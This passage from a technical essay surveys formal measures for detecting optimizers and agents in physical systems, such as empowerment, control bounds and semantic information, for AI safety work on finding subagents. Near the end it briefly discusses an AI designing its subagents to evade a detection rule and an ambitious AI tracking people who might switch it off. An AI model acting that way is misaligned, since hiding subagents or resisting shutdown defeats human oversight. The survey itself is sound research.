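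Dovetail more readily assigns optimization to a region. Its test is to swap only that region and see whether the optimization stops. The liver passes, as the robot's battery did, because the money-making stops when the liver fails. *Optimizer* adds that a region may stop being an optimizer when someone moves it or changes its surroundings, and it measures robustness by how much the surroundings can change before the region fails. This helps a little in distinguishing a liver from a brain, but both work only in a narrow range of surroundings.

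Retargetability suggests a better version of the swap, in which we ask whether a change to the region redirects the optimization rather than whether it stops it. A person whose liver fails can't make money, and one given a different healthy liver makes money as before, but no liver would make her use the same skill to give her money away. However, a small change to the robot's code could make it carry the ball to the top of the valley instead of the bottom. Flint writes that changes of this kind may point to something like an agent. This seems to be the most useful idea in his essay for locating optimizers, although he then recommends dropping the concept.

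However, a familiar weakness of the redirection test is that it finds whatever holds the goal, which may be a tiny part of the optimizer or outside it. For example, if the robot reads its instructions from a card on the wall, the card passes the test.

A later reviewer of Flint's essay is more sceptical of the whole approach, arguing that his definition amounts to that of an attractor, a standard idea in the mathematics of changing systems, and leaves out learning. The reviewer says that an agent can steer many different worlds toward its goal without knowing in advance which one it is in, and that a definition without this condition would have to count pandemics and runaway global warming among the risks from optimization. Dovetail accepts most of this consequence. Its *Defining optimization* counts attractors as optimizers and treats agents as the more interesting class.

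### Freezing the suspect

Bostock, who writes on the forum LessWrong, proposed a measure that tests whether a region responds to disturbances. It divides the world into the suspected optimizer, A, and everything else. It then compares three histories:

- In the original history, nobody interferes.
- In the responding history, someone slightly changes one variable outside A, called n, and everything, including A, reacts.
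- In the frozen history, someone makes the same change to n, but A repeats exactly what it did in the original history.

The measure looks at how far a later variable, m, ends up from its original value in the second and third histories. In terms of derivatives, and converted to bits, it is

Op = −log₂ | (∂m/∂n with A responding) / (∂m/∂n with A frozen) |.

The score is positive if A's response shrinks the effect of the disturbance, zero if it makes no difference and negative if it makes the effect larger.

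Bostock's example is a room at 35 degrees with a thermostat set to 25. At each step, the thermostat records how far the room was above 25 degrees one step earlier, and the room cools by 1% of the thermostat's previous reading. Suppose someone warms the room by 1 degree at the start. If the thermostat is frozen, meaning its readings stay as they would have been without the added warmth, the room is still 1 degree warmer after 100 steps than it would have been. If the thermostat responds, the room is only 0.37 degrees warmer. The score is −log₂ 0.37, or about 1.4 bits. Doubling the thermostat's strength roughly doubles the score. Large temperature swings from outside don't change the score, because they equally affect the unwarmed room, the warmed room with the thermostat frozen, and the warmed room with it responding.

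The bottle cap does the same thing whether or not someone moves the water, so holding its behavior fixed changes nothing, and the measure correctly gives it a score of 0. The sides of a valley also score 0.

Bostock also tried the Lorenz equations, a simple three-variable model of convection. With one choice of settings, all three variables settle to zero, but the score for the first is negative because a disturbance to the second fades more slowly when the first can respond. An observer couldn't tell from the convergence alone that the first variable doesn't contribute to it.

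Real heating and cooling equipment has a maximum power. When the room is far from 25 degrees, the thermostat runs the equipment at full power whether or not somebody has added another degree. Its response to the disturbance is zero, so its score is also zero, even though the equipment is running at full power. To fix this, Bostock adds up the reduction in sensitivity over many starting temperatures. For a thermostat that can change the temperature by 1 degree per unit of time, the total after 10 units is 19.96. This is close to 20, the width in degrees of the range from which it can bring the room to the right temperature in that time.

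The score is undefined for both the toy controller and the volcano. Each overwrites the valley regardless of what is there, so the disturbance disappears in both the responding and the frozen histories, and the formula gives 0 divided by 0. To distinguish the controller from the volcano, we would have to disturb the valleys after the patterns appear.

The measure also gives false positives. If someone presses down on a parked car, the springs push back harder and the car rises again. If the springs only repeated their earlier force, the car would stay down, so the springs score like a thermostat. The measure detects feedback, which most optimizers use but which is also common in things nobody would call optimizers.

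In *Causal Information Exchange as a Necessary Condition for Adaptive Regulation*, LuValle, Uthamacumaran and Zenil (2026) instead control the surroundings of a chosen region in a grid of cells that are either on or off. They flip one cell inside the region, make every cell outside it follow the history it would have had without the flip, and measure how much of the effect remains inside the region later. They warn that a low result doesn't count against agency, since a mechanism that corrects disturbances may have erased the effect. Bostock's measure would give that erasure a high score.

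LuValle and colleagues also construct controllers that have identical information scores but opposite results at their task. Similarly, a thermostat with its wires crossed, which heats the room more as the room gets warmer, exchanges information with the room much as a normal thermostat does. Bostock's measure gives the miswired thermostat −1.4 bits after 100 steps, and the negative sign distinguishes it from a good thermostat, which the information measures can't do.

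### Keeping future paths open

Wissner-Gross and Freer (2013), in *Causal Entropic Forces*, connect intelligence with the opposite of narrowing. They propose that a physical system behaves intelligently when something pushes it toward states from which it could follow the widest variety of future paths. Their causal path entropy measures that variety over a period τ:

S(x, τ) = −k Σ P(path | start at x) ln P(path | start at x),

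where k is Boltzmann's constant, which converts entropy to physical units, and the sum is strictly an integral over all possible paths. The push is then

force = T × (the gradient of S),

so it points in the direction in which path entropy rises fastest, and T sets its strength.

They simulated four systems:

- A particle in a box moved to the middle, as far as it could get from the walls.
- A cart with a hanging pole swung the pole upright and kept it balanced.
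- A large disk that couldn't fit into a tube knocked a smaller disk into it, which freed a third disk stuck inside. This was modelled on tests of tool use in chimpanzees and crows.
- Two disks in separate compartments lined up and pushed down together on the two ends of a string, which brought an object within reach of both. This was modelled on tests of cooperation in animals.

The disks had no instructions to use tools or cooperate. Wissner-Gross and Freer suggest that the force could be the basis of a general physical model of adaptive behaviour.

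An optimizer can narrow outcomes while keeping many future paths open. An upright pole is a very narrow outcome, but the cart can easily swing the pole from there to any other angle. Armstrong's resource-gathering agent similarly built a paperclip factory to keep its options open until it learned its goal. But an optimizer that knows its goal eventually has to use up its options. For example, once a carpenter has cut and glued her planks, she can make fewer things from them. A searcher who looked for growing numbers of future paths might therefore find optimizers while they prepare and lose them once they start pursuing their goals.

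The simulations also don't locate optimizers, because Wissner-Gross and Freer chose which parts to push, such as the cart and not the pole. Calculating the push requires working out where many possible paths lead, which their simulation did from outside the system. They suggest that real agents might do this by sampling futures from a learned model of the world, in which case the model would account for much of the intelligence.

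Kappen (2013), in *Comment*, made the more basic objection that the force in the reported examples should be zero. If each step of a path depends only on the current state plus random noise, the path entropy is the sum of the entropies of the individual steps. Each step's entropy depends only on the noise, so if the noise is the same everywhere, the path entropy is the same from every starting point. Its gradient, and therefore the force, is zero. For example, a walker who tosses a fair coin to go left or right has 10 bits of path entropy over 10 steps wherever she starts.

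Absorbing walls could make a difference, because paths would end there, but the paper describes things bouncing off. Kappen allows that hidden variables might explain the tool and cooperation results, though not the particle in the box or the balancing pole. In continuous time, the path entropy becomes infinite. One can replace it with a comparison between two kinds of motion, but the paper doesn't specify the second kind. The objection is strong because it applies to the formula itself and to the simplest examples, where the claimed explanation should be clearest.

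Canessa (2013), in *Comment on Phys. Rev. Lett. 110, 168702 (2013): Causal Entropic Forces*, called the claim that adaptive behaviour maximises the diversity of future paths "only partially true". Gary Marcus and Ernie Davis also criticised the work in the New Yorker. The science writer Philip Ball at first protested, but in *Stuck in the middle again* (2013) he wrote that he might have spoken too hastily. He still found the paper interesting and soberly presented, but thought the critics were mainly targeting claims Wissner-Gross had made for it elsewhere, especially in a video for his start-up, Entropica.

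Researchers have continued to use the idea. *Entropically Driven Agents* (2025) describes agents that navigate by moving toward higher path entropy, and cites earlier work in which populations of such agents formed spatial patterns. *Complex behavior from intrinsic motivation to occupy action-state path space* (2022) proposes that the goal of behaviour is to maximise the future variety of an agent's actions as well as of the states it passes through. Its agents have no built-in goal of eating or escaping, but they do both when necessary to keep moving. Kappen's argument doesn't directly apply here, because an agent's choices can depend on its state, unlike uniform noise.

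*Belief-Based Maximum Occupancy Principle and Active Inference* (2026) compares this approach with active inference, a theory in which agents act to keep their observations predictable and their condition stable. On a grid with food sources, the agent that sought variety survived longer than active-inference agents that explored equally widely. This is good evidence that keeping paths open can produce sensible behaviour in an already defined agent. It is much weaker support for using open paths to find optimizers in a physical description, because things without goals can also gain many paths, as water does when someone uncaps its bottle.

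## Control capacity and information useful to the system itself

Armstrong's test measures what an outside evaluator gains by knowing about a region. But information can also be valuable to the region that holds it. A bird's memory of where it hid its seeds is useless to an evaluator who wants the resources of the solar system, but it may determine whether the bird survives the winter. Conversely, information about a volcano's state is very useful to the people who live below it but not to the volcano. Several other measures quantify what a region can do, or what it gains by carrying information about its surroundings.

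### Empowerment

Klyubin, Polani and Nehaniv introduced empowerment in 2005 to measure how much an agent can influence what it will later perceive. *Empowerment* (2013), an introduction to the subject, defines it as the channel capacity from the agent's actions to its own sensors at a later time:

empowerment = max over p(a) of I(A; S),

where A is a sequence of actions, S is the sensor reading afterwards, and p(a) is the frequency of each sequence. *Thermodynamic Limits of Physical Intelligence* (2026) gives the simplest cases. If the agent's actions do nothing, its empowerment is 0 bits, and if it can reliably choose among N distinguishable results, its empowerment is log₂ N bits.

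For example, suppose a robot on a square grid senses which square it is in and can either stay there or step north, south, east or west.

| Position | Squares within 1 step | Empowerment | Squares within 2 steps | Empowerment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Open floor | 5 | 2.32 bits | 13 | 3.70 bits |
| Corner | 3 | 1.58 bits | 6 | 2.58 bits |
| Walled in on all sides | 1 | 0 bits | 1 | 0 bits |

If a strong wind carried the robot to a random square no matter what it did, the robot would have many possible futures but no empowerment. Empowerment differs mainly in this way from causal entropic forces, which depend on how many futures are possible, whether or not the agent can choose among them.

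Like channel capacity in the intervention test, empowerment doesn't depend on what the agent usually does, so a robot known to go north still has 2.32 bits of empowerment on open floor. *Goal Revelation as a Bridge Between Information-Theoretic Empowerment and Capability-Based Human Power* (2026) describes the maximising behaviour as a way to score a state, not a model of what the person will do.

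Empowerment depends on what the agent knows. Suppose a button toggles a lamp that is equally likely to be on or off. The lamp ends up on half the time whether or not the agent presses the button. *Why collective behaviours self-organise to criticality* (2024) distinguishes general empowerment, which averages over the states of the world before calculating the capacity, from context-dependent empowerment, which calculates the capacity separately for each state. For the lamp, general empowerment is 0 bits and context-dependent empowerment is 1 bit. The original definition also fixes the whole sequence of actions in advance. *Goal Revelation* lets each action depend on everything the agent has observed so far, which seems fairer to an agent that uses its observations to choose what to do.

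All of these versions start from a list of the agent's actions and sensors, and the score depends on that list. If the robot senses only which column it is in, its one-step empowerment on open floor falls from 2.32 to 1.58 bits. *Multi-Agent Empowerment and Emergence of Complex Behavior in Groups* (2026) makes the choice explicit by including in its formula a "sensor" that selects which parts of the future state the agent seeks to control.

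A searcher with an unlabelled physical description has no such list. If she calls the toy volcano's 2-bit state its action and the ash-covered ground its sensor, the volcano has 2 bits of empowerment, the same as the controller. To avoid this, she would have to already know that a robot's motor is an actuator and a volcano's magma isn't. Without that knowledge, empowerment differs from the earlier intervention scores only in requiring that the effects of an action come back to the region. This requirement excludes very little, because almost anything that affects its surroundings is affected by them in return.

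### Controllability and driver nodes

Control theory has an older pair of ideas that correspond to Armstrong's two tests. A system is observable if someone who watches its outputs for long enough can work out its complete state. It is controllable if someone can use its inputs to bring it from any state to any other. The standard case is a linear system with n variables,

x(t + 1) = A x(t) + B u(t),

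where x is the state, u the inputs, A the matrix of effects that the variables have on one another, and B the matrix that determines where the inputs enter. Kalman's condition is that the system is controllable exactly when the matrix

[ B, AB, A²B, …, Aⁿ⁻¹B ]

has rank n. In other words, as the inputs spread through the system, they can push it in n independent directions. *Information-theoretic formulation of dynamical systems* (2021) redefines both ideas in terms of mutual information, so that one can ask how much of a state someone could learn or change.

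In 2011 Liu, Slotine and Barabási asked how few nodes someone would need to push to control a whole network. Checking Kalman's condition requires knowing the strength of every link, which is often unknown. *Control Principles of Complex Networks* (2015) explains how the pattern of links can be enough. We pick the largest set of links in which no two start at the same node and no two end at the same node. The nodes that none of these links point to are the driver nodes, which need an input from outside.

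In a chain where A affects B and B affects C, we can pick both links, so A is the only driver node. If a general sends orders to three soldiers, all three links start at the general, so we can pick only one. That leaves two soldiers without a picked link leading to them, and the general has none because nobody gives her orders. This network therefore needs three driver nodes, the general and any two soldiers. The general alone isn't enough because anything she sends reaches all three soldiers in fixed proportions, so she can't control them independently.

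Someone looking for an optimizer in this network would presumably choose the general. The driver nodes instead show where an outsider would have to intervene to get complete control, which needn't be where any control already happens. In both model and real networks, driver nodes tend not to be hubs, the nodes with the most links. *Why we live in hierarchies* (2017) describes this as the most counterintuitive result of the 2011 work.

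The method also gives more than one answer. *Control contribution identifies top driver nodes in complex networks* (2019) points out that a network can have several smallest sets of driver nodes, with some nodes in all of them and others in few. Our small army has three such sets, and only the general is in every one. That is encouraging, but the number of drivers depends heavily on how we draw the network. According to *Controlling edge dynamics in complex networks* (2011), if every node also affects its own next state, one control signal is enough, although it has to reach every node directly. So if we model the general and the soldiers as partly continuing what they were doing, the army needs one signal instead of three.

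### How much a controller has to sense

Controllability concerns what someone could do to a system. Touchette and Lloyd (2000), in *Information-Theoretic Limits of Control*, instead consider how much a controller actually narrows the system's state, and how much it must know to do so. They compare blind controllers, whose actions don't depend on the system's state, with sighted ones, whose actions do. Let X be the state before the action, C the controller's action and X′ the state afterwards. Then

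H(X) − H(X′) ≤ B + I(X; C),

where B is the largest reduction in entropy that any blind controller could achieve. Each bit of reduction beyond B therefore requires the controller to sense at least one bit about the system.

In their example, the system is a single bit, equally likely to be 0 or 1, and the controller can either flip it or leave it alone. A controller that can't see the bit can't reduce its entropy, because the bit is still equally likely to be 0 or 1 after a flip. A controller that can see the bit flips it only when it is 1, so the bit always ends as 0. This controller senses 1 bit of information and removes 1 bit of entropy, which is the limit.

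*Proof Explained* sets out why the bound holds in general. Consider only the occasions when a sighted controller takes a particular action c. On these occasions, it does the same as a blind controller that always takes action c and happens to face only the states that lead the sighted one to choose c. The reduction can't be larger than B, so

H(X | C = c) − H(X′ | C = c) ≤ B.

Averaging over the actions gives H(X | C) − H(X′ | C) ≤ B. By the definition of mutual information, H(X | C) = H(X) − I(X; C). Knowing the action can't increase uncertainty about the result on average, so H(X′ | C) ≤ H(X′). Combining these gives the bound.

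B is easy to get wrong because it is the best blind result over all possible starting distributions, including ones that never occur. Suppose a computer holds a hidden string of five bits and a player guesses it. A correct guess turns the string into 00000, and a wrong guess replaces it with a random string other than 00000. If the hidden string is equally likely to be either of two candidates, a player who sees it removes 1 bit of entropy, while the best blind player is wrong half the time and adds about 2.5 bits. If B were set to −2.5, the formula would imply that the player who sees the string adds at least 1.5 bits, when that player actually removes 1. The correct B is 0, which a blind player achieves when only one string is possible and the guess is always right.

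The bound can let a searcher infer that a system is sensing its surroundings without looking inside it. *Proof Explained* gives an example with a gentler game, in which a wrong guess leaves the string unchanged and B is 1 bit. Suppose all 32 strings are equally likely at the start and the player reduces the entropy by 2.17 bits, from 5 to 2.83. Subtracting B shows that the player must have at least 1.17 bits of information about the string. This player actually has 4 bits, because it sees the first four bits of the string and always guesses that the fifth is 1. If the searcher starts the same player only on strings that end in 1, every guess is correct and the guaranteed minimum rises to 3 bits. Trying different starting conditions can therefore reveal much more than watching what normally happens.

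The bound is most demanding in chaotic systems, where uncertainty grows under even the best blind action. If small errors double at each step whatever the controller does, uncertainty grows by 1 bit per step, and the controller needs to sense at least 1 bit per step to stop the growth. Something that kept a chaotic system in a narrow range for a long time, using only actions that can't stop errors from doubling, would have to be sensing the system's state.

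However, the bound limits only narrowing. Each bit an agent senses can add much more than one bit to its control capacity. Suppose a computer accepts a new million-bit program from anyone who enters a 40-bit code, and the code changes randomly every day. An agent that can't see the code has a control capacity of about a millionth of a bit, and seeing the code raises this to a million bits.

### Narrowing without looking

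The controller had to sense the single bit to control it, because flipping the bit and leaving it alone both keep 0 and 1 distinct. Touchette and Lloyd point out that a controller wouldn't need this information if it could use "dissipative" actions. Their later paper, *Information-theoretic approach to the study of control systems*, describes these as actions that map many starting states onto fewer final ones.

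When lava fills a valley with rock, it greatly narrows the range of possible outcomes without sensing anything about the valley. The valley ends up much the same whether it previously held a forest, a village or a lake. Because the fundamental laws of physics are reversible, a reduction in entropy in one place requires at least as large an increase elsewhere. The heat that lava gives off is more than enough to provide that increase.

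In the toy world, the controller and the volcano each remove 6 of the 8 bits of entropy in a valley without sensing its state. B is 8 bits, because a controller that always chose pattern 3 would leave no uncertainty. The bound therefore correctly implies that neither needs sensing to do this, so it can't be used to tell them apart.

A drastic blind action can also hide real sensing, because B is the best result of any available blind action, whether or not the controller uses it. Suppose a watchmaker assembles a watch from loose parts and examines each part before putting it in. If she could instead have melted all the parts into one lump, B would be at least as large as the reduction she achieved, and the bound would no longer show that she looked at anything. To use the bound well, a searcher would have to exclude melting from the watchmaker's possible actions, which would be hard to do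 before finding the watchmaker.

### What a system needs to know to survive

Unlike a volcano, a watchmaker benefits from information about the valley. To measure this benefit, we need a notion of what is good for a system that doesn't assume the system has goals. Kolchinsky and Wolpert (2018) use continued existence in *Semantic information, autonomous agency, and nonequilibrium statistical physics*. They define semantic information as the information a system has about its environment that is causally necessary for the system to go on existing.

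Someone first divides the world into a system X and an environment Y, and chooses a length of time τ and a starting distribution p(x, y). Viability measures how well the system still exists at the end:

V = −H(X at time τ).

Kolchinsky and Wolpert's measure of viability is high if the system stays within a small range of states. Living things have to do this, because almost any rearrangement of their parts would be dead. They cite an estimate that the possible arrangements of the atoms in an *E. coli* bacterium outnumber the living ones by a factor of about 2 to the power of 46 million.

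The next step is to scramble the correlations between the system and its surroundings by replacing p(x, y) with p(x)p(y). The system and the environment each have the same range of states as before, but the system's state no longer carries any information about the environment. Both then evolve according to the usual laws. The value of the information is the resulting drop in viability:

value = V(original) − V(scrambled) = H(scrambled X at time τ) − H(original X at time τ).

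Kolchinsky and Wolpert illustrate it with three thought experiments:

- If someone swaps rocks between fields and waits a year, about as many rocks crumble as would have done anyway. The value of information is very low.
- If someone moves hurricanes around the summertime Caribbean and waits an hour, they persist about as well as before, because there is still warm water below and cool air above. The value is low again, even though a hurricane, unlike a rock, needs a constant supply of energy.
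- If someone moves birds that have hidden food to other parts of the forest and waits a year, the birds can't find their food and more of them die. The value is high.

The value can also be negative. Their example is a mutant bacterium that senses where food is and swims away from it. It would do better with no information.

The dinghy owner could ignore information that didn't help her, but a bacterium can't, because scrambling changes its information without changing how it responds.

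### Meaningful and meaningless bits

Not all of a system's information helps it survive. Suppose a system has 1,001 bits of mutual information with its environment, and only the bit specifying which of two places contains food is useful. To find the useful part, Kolchinsky and Wolpert partially scramble the correlations by merging some states of the environment so that the system can no longer distinguish them. The amount of semantic information is the smallest amount of mutual information that leaves viability as high as it was before the scrambling.

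They demonstrate this with a small simulation. Food is in one of five places in a row, and an agent starts in the middle with the food's exact location in its memory. The agent walks towards the food and eats it once within one place of it. If the agent goes too long without eating, it dies, which in this model means entering a high-entropy state from which it has almost no chance of returning.

The agent has log₂ 5 = 2.32 bits of information about where the food is. But it can reach food in any of the three middle places without moving, so it only needs to know whether the food is at the left end, at the right end or in the middle. These have probabilities of 1/5, 1/5 and 3/5, so telling them apart takes 1.37 bits, which means about 60% of the agent's information is semantic. Scrambling all of the agent's information lowers its viability after five time steps by 22.1 bits.

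The value is therefore about 9.5 times the number of bits the agent had. In practice the ratio can be far larger. Kolchinsky and Wolpert imagine a hamburger with a million joules of energy in one of two places, and a system that has time to visit only one of them. Learning where the hamburger is takes at least 3 × 10⁻²¹ joules at room temperature, while a system that guesses misses out on half a million joules on average.

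The information discussed so far is what the system has at the start. The definition also covers information that the system picks up along the way, such as a bacterium's repeated measurements of which direction food is in. Kolchinsky and Wolpert measure this with transfer entropy from the environment to the system. Transfer entropy alone couldn't distinguish the record from the controller, but they also interfere with the flow of information and see whether the system does worse. This excludes correlations that do nothing for the system.

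### What survival leaves out

In the toy world, this measure finally gives the volcano a score of 0, since the volcano would last just as long whatever was in the valley. The record also scores 0, because a sheet of paper survives equally well whether or not it matches the controller's goal. Unfortunately, the controller scores 0 too, because it never senses its valley and doesn't depend on it.

That might be acceptable for such a crude controller, but the same problem affects more sophisticated optimizers whose goals don't require them to survive. A chess program can use a great deal of information about the board, but it remains equally intact whether it wins or loses. A homing torpedo explodes if it finds its target and may sink in one piece if it misses. Judged by survival, its information therefore has negative value, like that of the bacterium that avoids food, even though the torpedo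 is working perfectly.

Kolchinsky and Wolpert answer a similar worry by saying that a system almost always has to stay in existence to achieve a goal over an extended period. This is a good reply for animals, and probably for the ambitious AI that Armstrong had in mind, which would need to know about people trying to switch it off. But the measure also picks out every bacterium and mouse, nearly all of which Armstrong's evaluator would ignore, so someone looking for powerful agents would still need a separate measure of importance.

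The low scores for nonliving things also depend on the starting distribution. Hurricanes score low partly because the example moves them only to other places where a hurricane can survive. If the distribution also included deserts with calm air above them, and we waited several days instead of an hour, scrambling would put half of the hurricanes over sand, where they would die out. If we measured viability by the number of surviving hurricanes, they would appear to have valuable information about where the warm water was. A searcher could avoid this by checking whether the hurricane steered itself toward warm water or merely formed there, but the formula for stored information doesn't distinguish between the two.

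Kolchinsky and Wolpert acknowledge that the researcher also chooses the viability function, and that using negative entropy for it has odd consequences. A rhinoceros and a human both have low entropy, so a person who reliably turned into a rhinoceros would count as having survived. They suggest that one might detect agents automatically by choosing the boundary, timescale and starting distribution that give the most semantic information, but they leave this for future work.

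### Foragers with faulty sensors

In *Semantic information in a model of resource gathering agents*, Sowinski, Carroll-Nellenback and colleagues (2023) tested the idea on simulated foragers. Each forager moves across a plain at constant speed and steadily burns fuel, while pieces of food appear at random and decay. When a piece of food comes within sensing range, the forager heads straight for it. It collects any food within its reach, which in the main simulations is a quarter of its sensing range.

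Viability here is the forager's expected lifetime. Sowinski and colleagues scrambled the forager's information by adding noise, η, to the direction in which it turns. Its heading is off by a random angle of up to 180η degrees either way, so it heads straight towards the food when η = 0 and in a completely random direction when η = 1. For noise levels in between, each sighting gives it log₂(1/η) bits of information. They ran 10,000 simulations at each of 200 noise levels, always starting the forager with half a tank of fuel.

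Small amounts of noise had almost no effect. As long as the forager was heading roughly the right way, it passed close enough to the food to collect it. Beyond a certain amount of noise it began to miss, and its expected lifetime fell sharply. Geometry gives the threshold:

bits needed per sighting = log₂( π / arcsin(reach / sensing range) ).

If the forager's reach is a quarter of its sensing range, its heading can be off by up to 14.5 degrees, so it needs about 3.6 bits. A perfect sensor would in theory provide infinitely many bits, because a direction can be specified to any precision, but the extra bits would shorten the forager's walk only slightly.

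Foragers with good enough sensors lasted about 750 time steps on average. The paper's formula gives about 42 steps for a forager with a useless sensor at the speed used in the main simulation. The threshold was the same at all six speeds tested, and also when the foragers searched for food by wandering randomly, alternating between searching and exploring, or mixing short and long moves.

This shows that the measure can separate useful information from useless information in a model with moving parts. It gives weaker support for ranking agents by their amount of semantic information. By the same formula, a forager whose reach was half its sensing range would need only 2.6 bits, because a longer reach requires less accurate aim. It would score lower than the original forager without being any less of an agent.

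Sowinski and colleagues also knew in advance the forager's boundary, which part was its sensor and what would kill it. They describe viability as coming from the system itself rather than from an external goal, but they had to choose expected lifetime as the measure. They note that hurricanes and cells both depend on a flow of energy, but only cells count as agents. They leave for future work whether a growing amount of semantic information marks the transition from one to the other.

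### What an optimal policy reveals

Semantic information depends on survival, but one can also ask how much an optimizer must know to achieve some other goal. In work first posted in February 2026, Harwood, Faustino and Altair (2026), in *Calculating Mutual Information between a Reward Maximizer and its Environment*, all of Dovetail, calculated how much information an optimal policy contains about the environment it is optimal for. A policy is a rule that gives an action for every state. With n states and m actions, they prove that the answer is exactly

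I(environment; optimal policy) = n log₂ m bits.

For example, with three states and two actions there are 2³ = 8 possible policies, and learning which one is optimal provides 3 bits. For a grid with 100 squares and five actions per square, it provides about 232 bits.

The proof relies on symmetry. An environment is a list of probabilities for moving from each state to each other state after each action, and the observer starts with no idea what these probabilities are. Swapping the effects of the actions in the right states turns any environment where one policy is optimal into an environment where a different policy is optimal. Every policy is therefore optimal in an equal share of the possible environments, since ties between policies are rare enough to ignore. Learning the optimal policy thus narrows the possible environments to one part in mⁿ, which gives the observer n log₂ m bits of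 information.

The result holds for any reward that depends only on the state and varies between states, whether the agent maximises its total reward over a limited time, its long-run average or a sum that gives less weight to later rewards. The other assumptions are more restrictive. The agent must see the exact state, have no memory, never act at random and follow an optimal policy. The observer's initial beliefs must also not favour any action over another. Harwood and colleagues leave open how much information a nearly optimal policy contains, which is a serious gap for applying the result to real agents.

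The Touchette–Lloyd bound concerns information about the current state of the world, such as which string a computer is holding. The new result concerns information about how the world works, but it leaves most of this unknown. Describing an environment with three states and two actions takes 12 independent probabilities, and 3 bits is very little information about 12 numbers of unlimited precision. *General agents need world models* proves a stronger result from a stronger assumption. It shows that an agent able to generalise across many multi-step goals must have learned a predictive model of its environment, which can be extracted from its policy. Nayebi (2026), in *What Capable Agents Must Know*, extends results of this kind to agents that see only part of their environment, and finds that they need something like a memory of their beliefs. Harwood and colleagues require success at only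 one goal, so they get only a partial model.

None of this requires the agent to contain anything that looks like a model. A table listing the right action for each state is enough. But a table of the same size filled in at random also takes n log₂ m bits to write down, and it contains no information about the environment. To tell the two tables apart, a searcher has to know that one of them is optimal, which requires knowing what the agent is supposed to achieve and which physical events count as its states and actions.

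## Telling agents from volcanoes and meteors

A searcher without that knowledge will keep finding natural disasters. A meteor on course for a city and a volcano about to erupt are both well worth knowing about and changing, but neither is steering toward anything. If the city were 500 kilometres further north, the meteor would still come down in the same place and hit empty ground.

More awkward cases have come up in discussions of the agent-like structure problem. The problem is whether anything that reliably steers distant parts of the world into a small set of states must contain a model of the world and a process that searches for plans.

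- A nuclear bomb reliably changes everything for miles around. Strictly speaking, the set of results is large, because rubble can lie in far more arrangements than a working city can. But to someone who asks only whether the buildings are standing, the result is very narrow.
- A pathogen could leave most of a large population coughing, though no virus particle has a model of anything.
- A program could wait for a day and then spread to other computers through a flaw nobody knows about. From outside, the first computer would seem to be taking over the internet, though it only follows a short list of instructions.

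One response is to count a system's maker as part of the system. A computer's memory would almost never contain such a program by chance, so perhaps the programmer should be included. But a random lump of matter is even less likely to be a programmer, so the same reasoning would extend to her parents and eventually to evolution.

A better response is that the bomb, the pathogen and the program don't adjust to their circumstances, whereas a capable agent would look for another way when blocked. The bomb works because hardly anything can withstand that much energy. The pathogen stops spreading when people become immune, unless it evolves, and the program stops when someone fixes the flaw.

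### Armstrong's repair

Armstrong had a similar idea in September 2015. In *The subagent problem is really hard*, he wrote that the best definition of subagents he had found was "reactive intelligences with planning abilities". A meteor heading for Earth should have a large influence on the future, but if the world contains a capable agent, the agent diverts the meteor, which then has little influence.

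One could score an object by how much it reduces the meteor's influence. Suppose a city is worth 100 and the meteor would destroy it. The meteor's influence is 100 with no agent around, but only 1 if an agent uses resources worth 1 to divert it, so the agent scores 99. A boulder on the far side of the Moon doesn't change the meteor's influence, so it scores 0.

The repair also makes the original mistake less worrying. A meteor can top the searcher's list only if nothing is going to stop it, which suggests that there is no capable agent or that the agent doesn't mind where the meteor lands. But a volcano could also remove the meteor's influence by burying the city a week before the impact. The volcano would get the full score of 100, so the searcher would also have to check that the city was still there.

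Armstrong had two objections of his own. He wanted a definition that would stop an AI from creating subagents, but he expected the AI to program its subagents not to be "reactive" in whatever sense the definition used. He also objected that an unknown agent could be sitting on the asteroid, ready to optimise the solar system if and only if it detects no subagent on Earth. The world without a subagent would then be the one that changes beyond recognition, and Armstrong writes that holes like this could "completely reverse the definition".

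The first objection is strong against a rule that the AI knows about, but weaker against a search, because a subagent that disguises itself by letting meteors hit its own machines does itself serious harm. The second has the same structure as Filan's game of Go, in which a champion takes over only if the first player fails, so it is less far-fetched than it sounds. A backup of this kind can mislead any test that compares the world with and without a region.

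### Using an agent as the detector

About three hours later, Armstrong posted *Agents detecting agents: counterfactual versus influence*, which tries to do without a definition. He argues that by the time people can build dangerous AIs, they will at least be able to produce examples of agents, which they can use as a scale for judging how important other agents are.

The most useful example is an expansionist agent, E, that fills all the space it can reach with its own machinery, including tracking devices. Suppose another agent, H, is hidden in that space. Either E finds H, or H hampers E's plans, or H hides so well that it has no visible effect on them. So if E judges H unimportant, H almost certainly is. Nobody has to build E, because the test only concerns what would happen if someone did.

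Let X be the event that a supposedly low-impact AI gets switched on, and Y the event that an unrestricted maximiser does. Armstrong would measure the importance of an event to a goal v by how much it changes the expected value of v, and he asks for two things:

importance(Y, given X) ≫ importance(X, given Y)

importance(X, given Y) ≈ importance(X, given not Y)

The maximiser should matter far more than the low-impact AI, and the low-impact AI should matter about equally whether or not the maximiser exists. Both conditions have to hold for a broad class of goals, excluding those that mention the AI directly, such as "make staples if it is on and paperclips if it is off". X would be very important to those goals however little the AI did. Armstrong also suggests comparing the AI with a weak maximiser that people could easily thwart, or with a person, whose importance one could measure by the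 effect of their death.

An evaluator like E should care less about meteors than a helpless one would. Suppose E would discover both a meteor and a rival ten years from now without any help. Pushing the meteor aside then might take slightly more fuel, but a rival with a ten-year head start could take 40% of the solar system, so E would much rather learn about the rival now.

This works only once E is powerful. In its first week, when all of E is in one building, a volcano next door is as serious a threat as any rival. The method also still measures influence and not agency. A large eruption would matter more to most goals than the death of a randomly chosen person, so on the human scale the volcano would outrank nearly every human. Some of the methods Armstrong lists four months later in *Tackling the subagent problem* are meant to ensure that, "though subagents may exist, they won't be very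 influential".

### Disturbing the valleys

In the toy world, we can test more directly whether a region reacts. Suppose the controller rewrites its valley at every step, while the volcano erupts once, at step 1. As in the ordinary intervention test, we set each region's state at random at the start. At step 5 we replace all sixteen valley cells with random values, and at step 10 we measure how many bits of information the region's initial state gives about the resulting pattern.

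| Region | Score without the disturbance | Score with the disturbance |
|---|---|---|
| Controller | 2 | 2 |
| Volcano that erupts once | 2 | 0 |
| Volcano with a 50% chance of erupting again | 2 | 0.96 |
| Volcano that is certain to erupt again | 2 | 2 |
| Record | 0 | 0 |

The controller restores its pattern and keeps its score of 2 bits. The first volcano has nothing left to erupt, so its valley stays random and its score falls to 0. This is the first intervention score to distinguish the controller from an ordinary volcano.

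The test fails on the last volcano. If the volcano erupts again in the same state, it lays down the same ash and scores as highly as the controller. The controller passes for the same reason. It doesn't detect the damage and would have rewritten the valley anyway. The pathogen also passes if people catch it again from the water supply after a doctor has cured them, and so does the program if it retakes computers that someone has cleaned.

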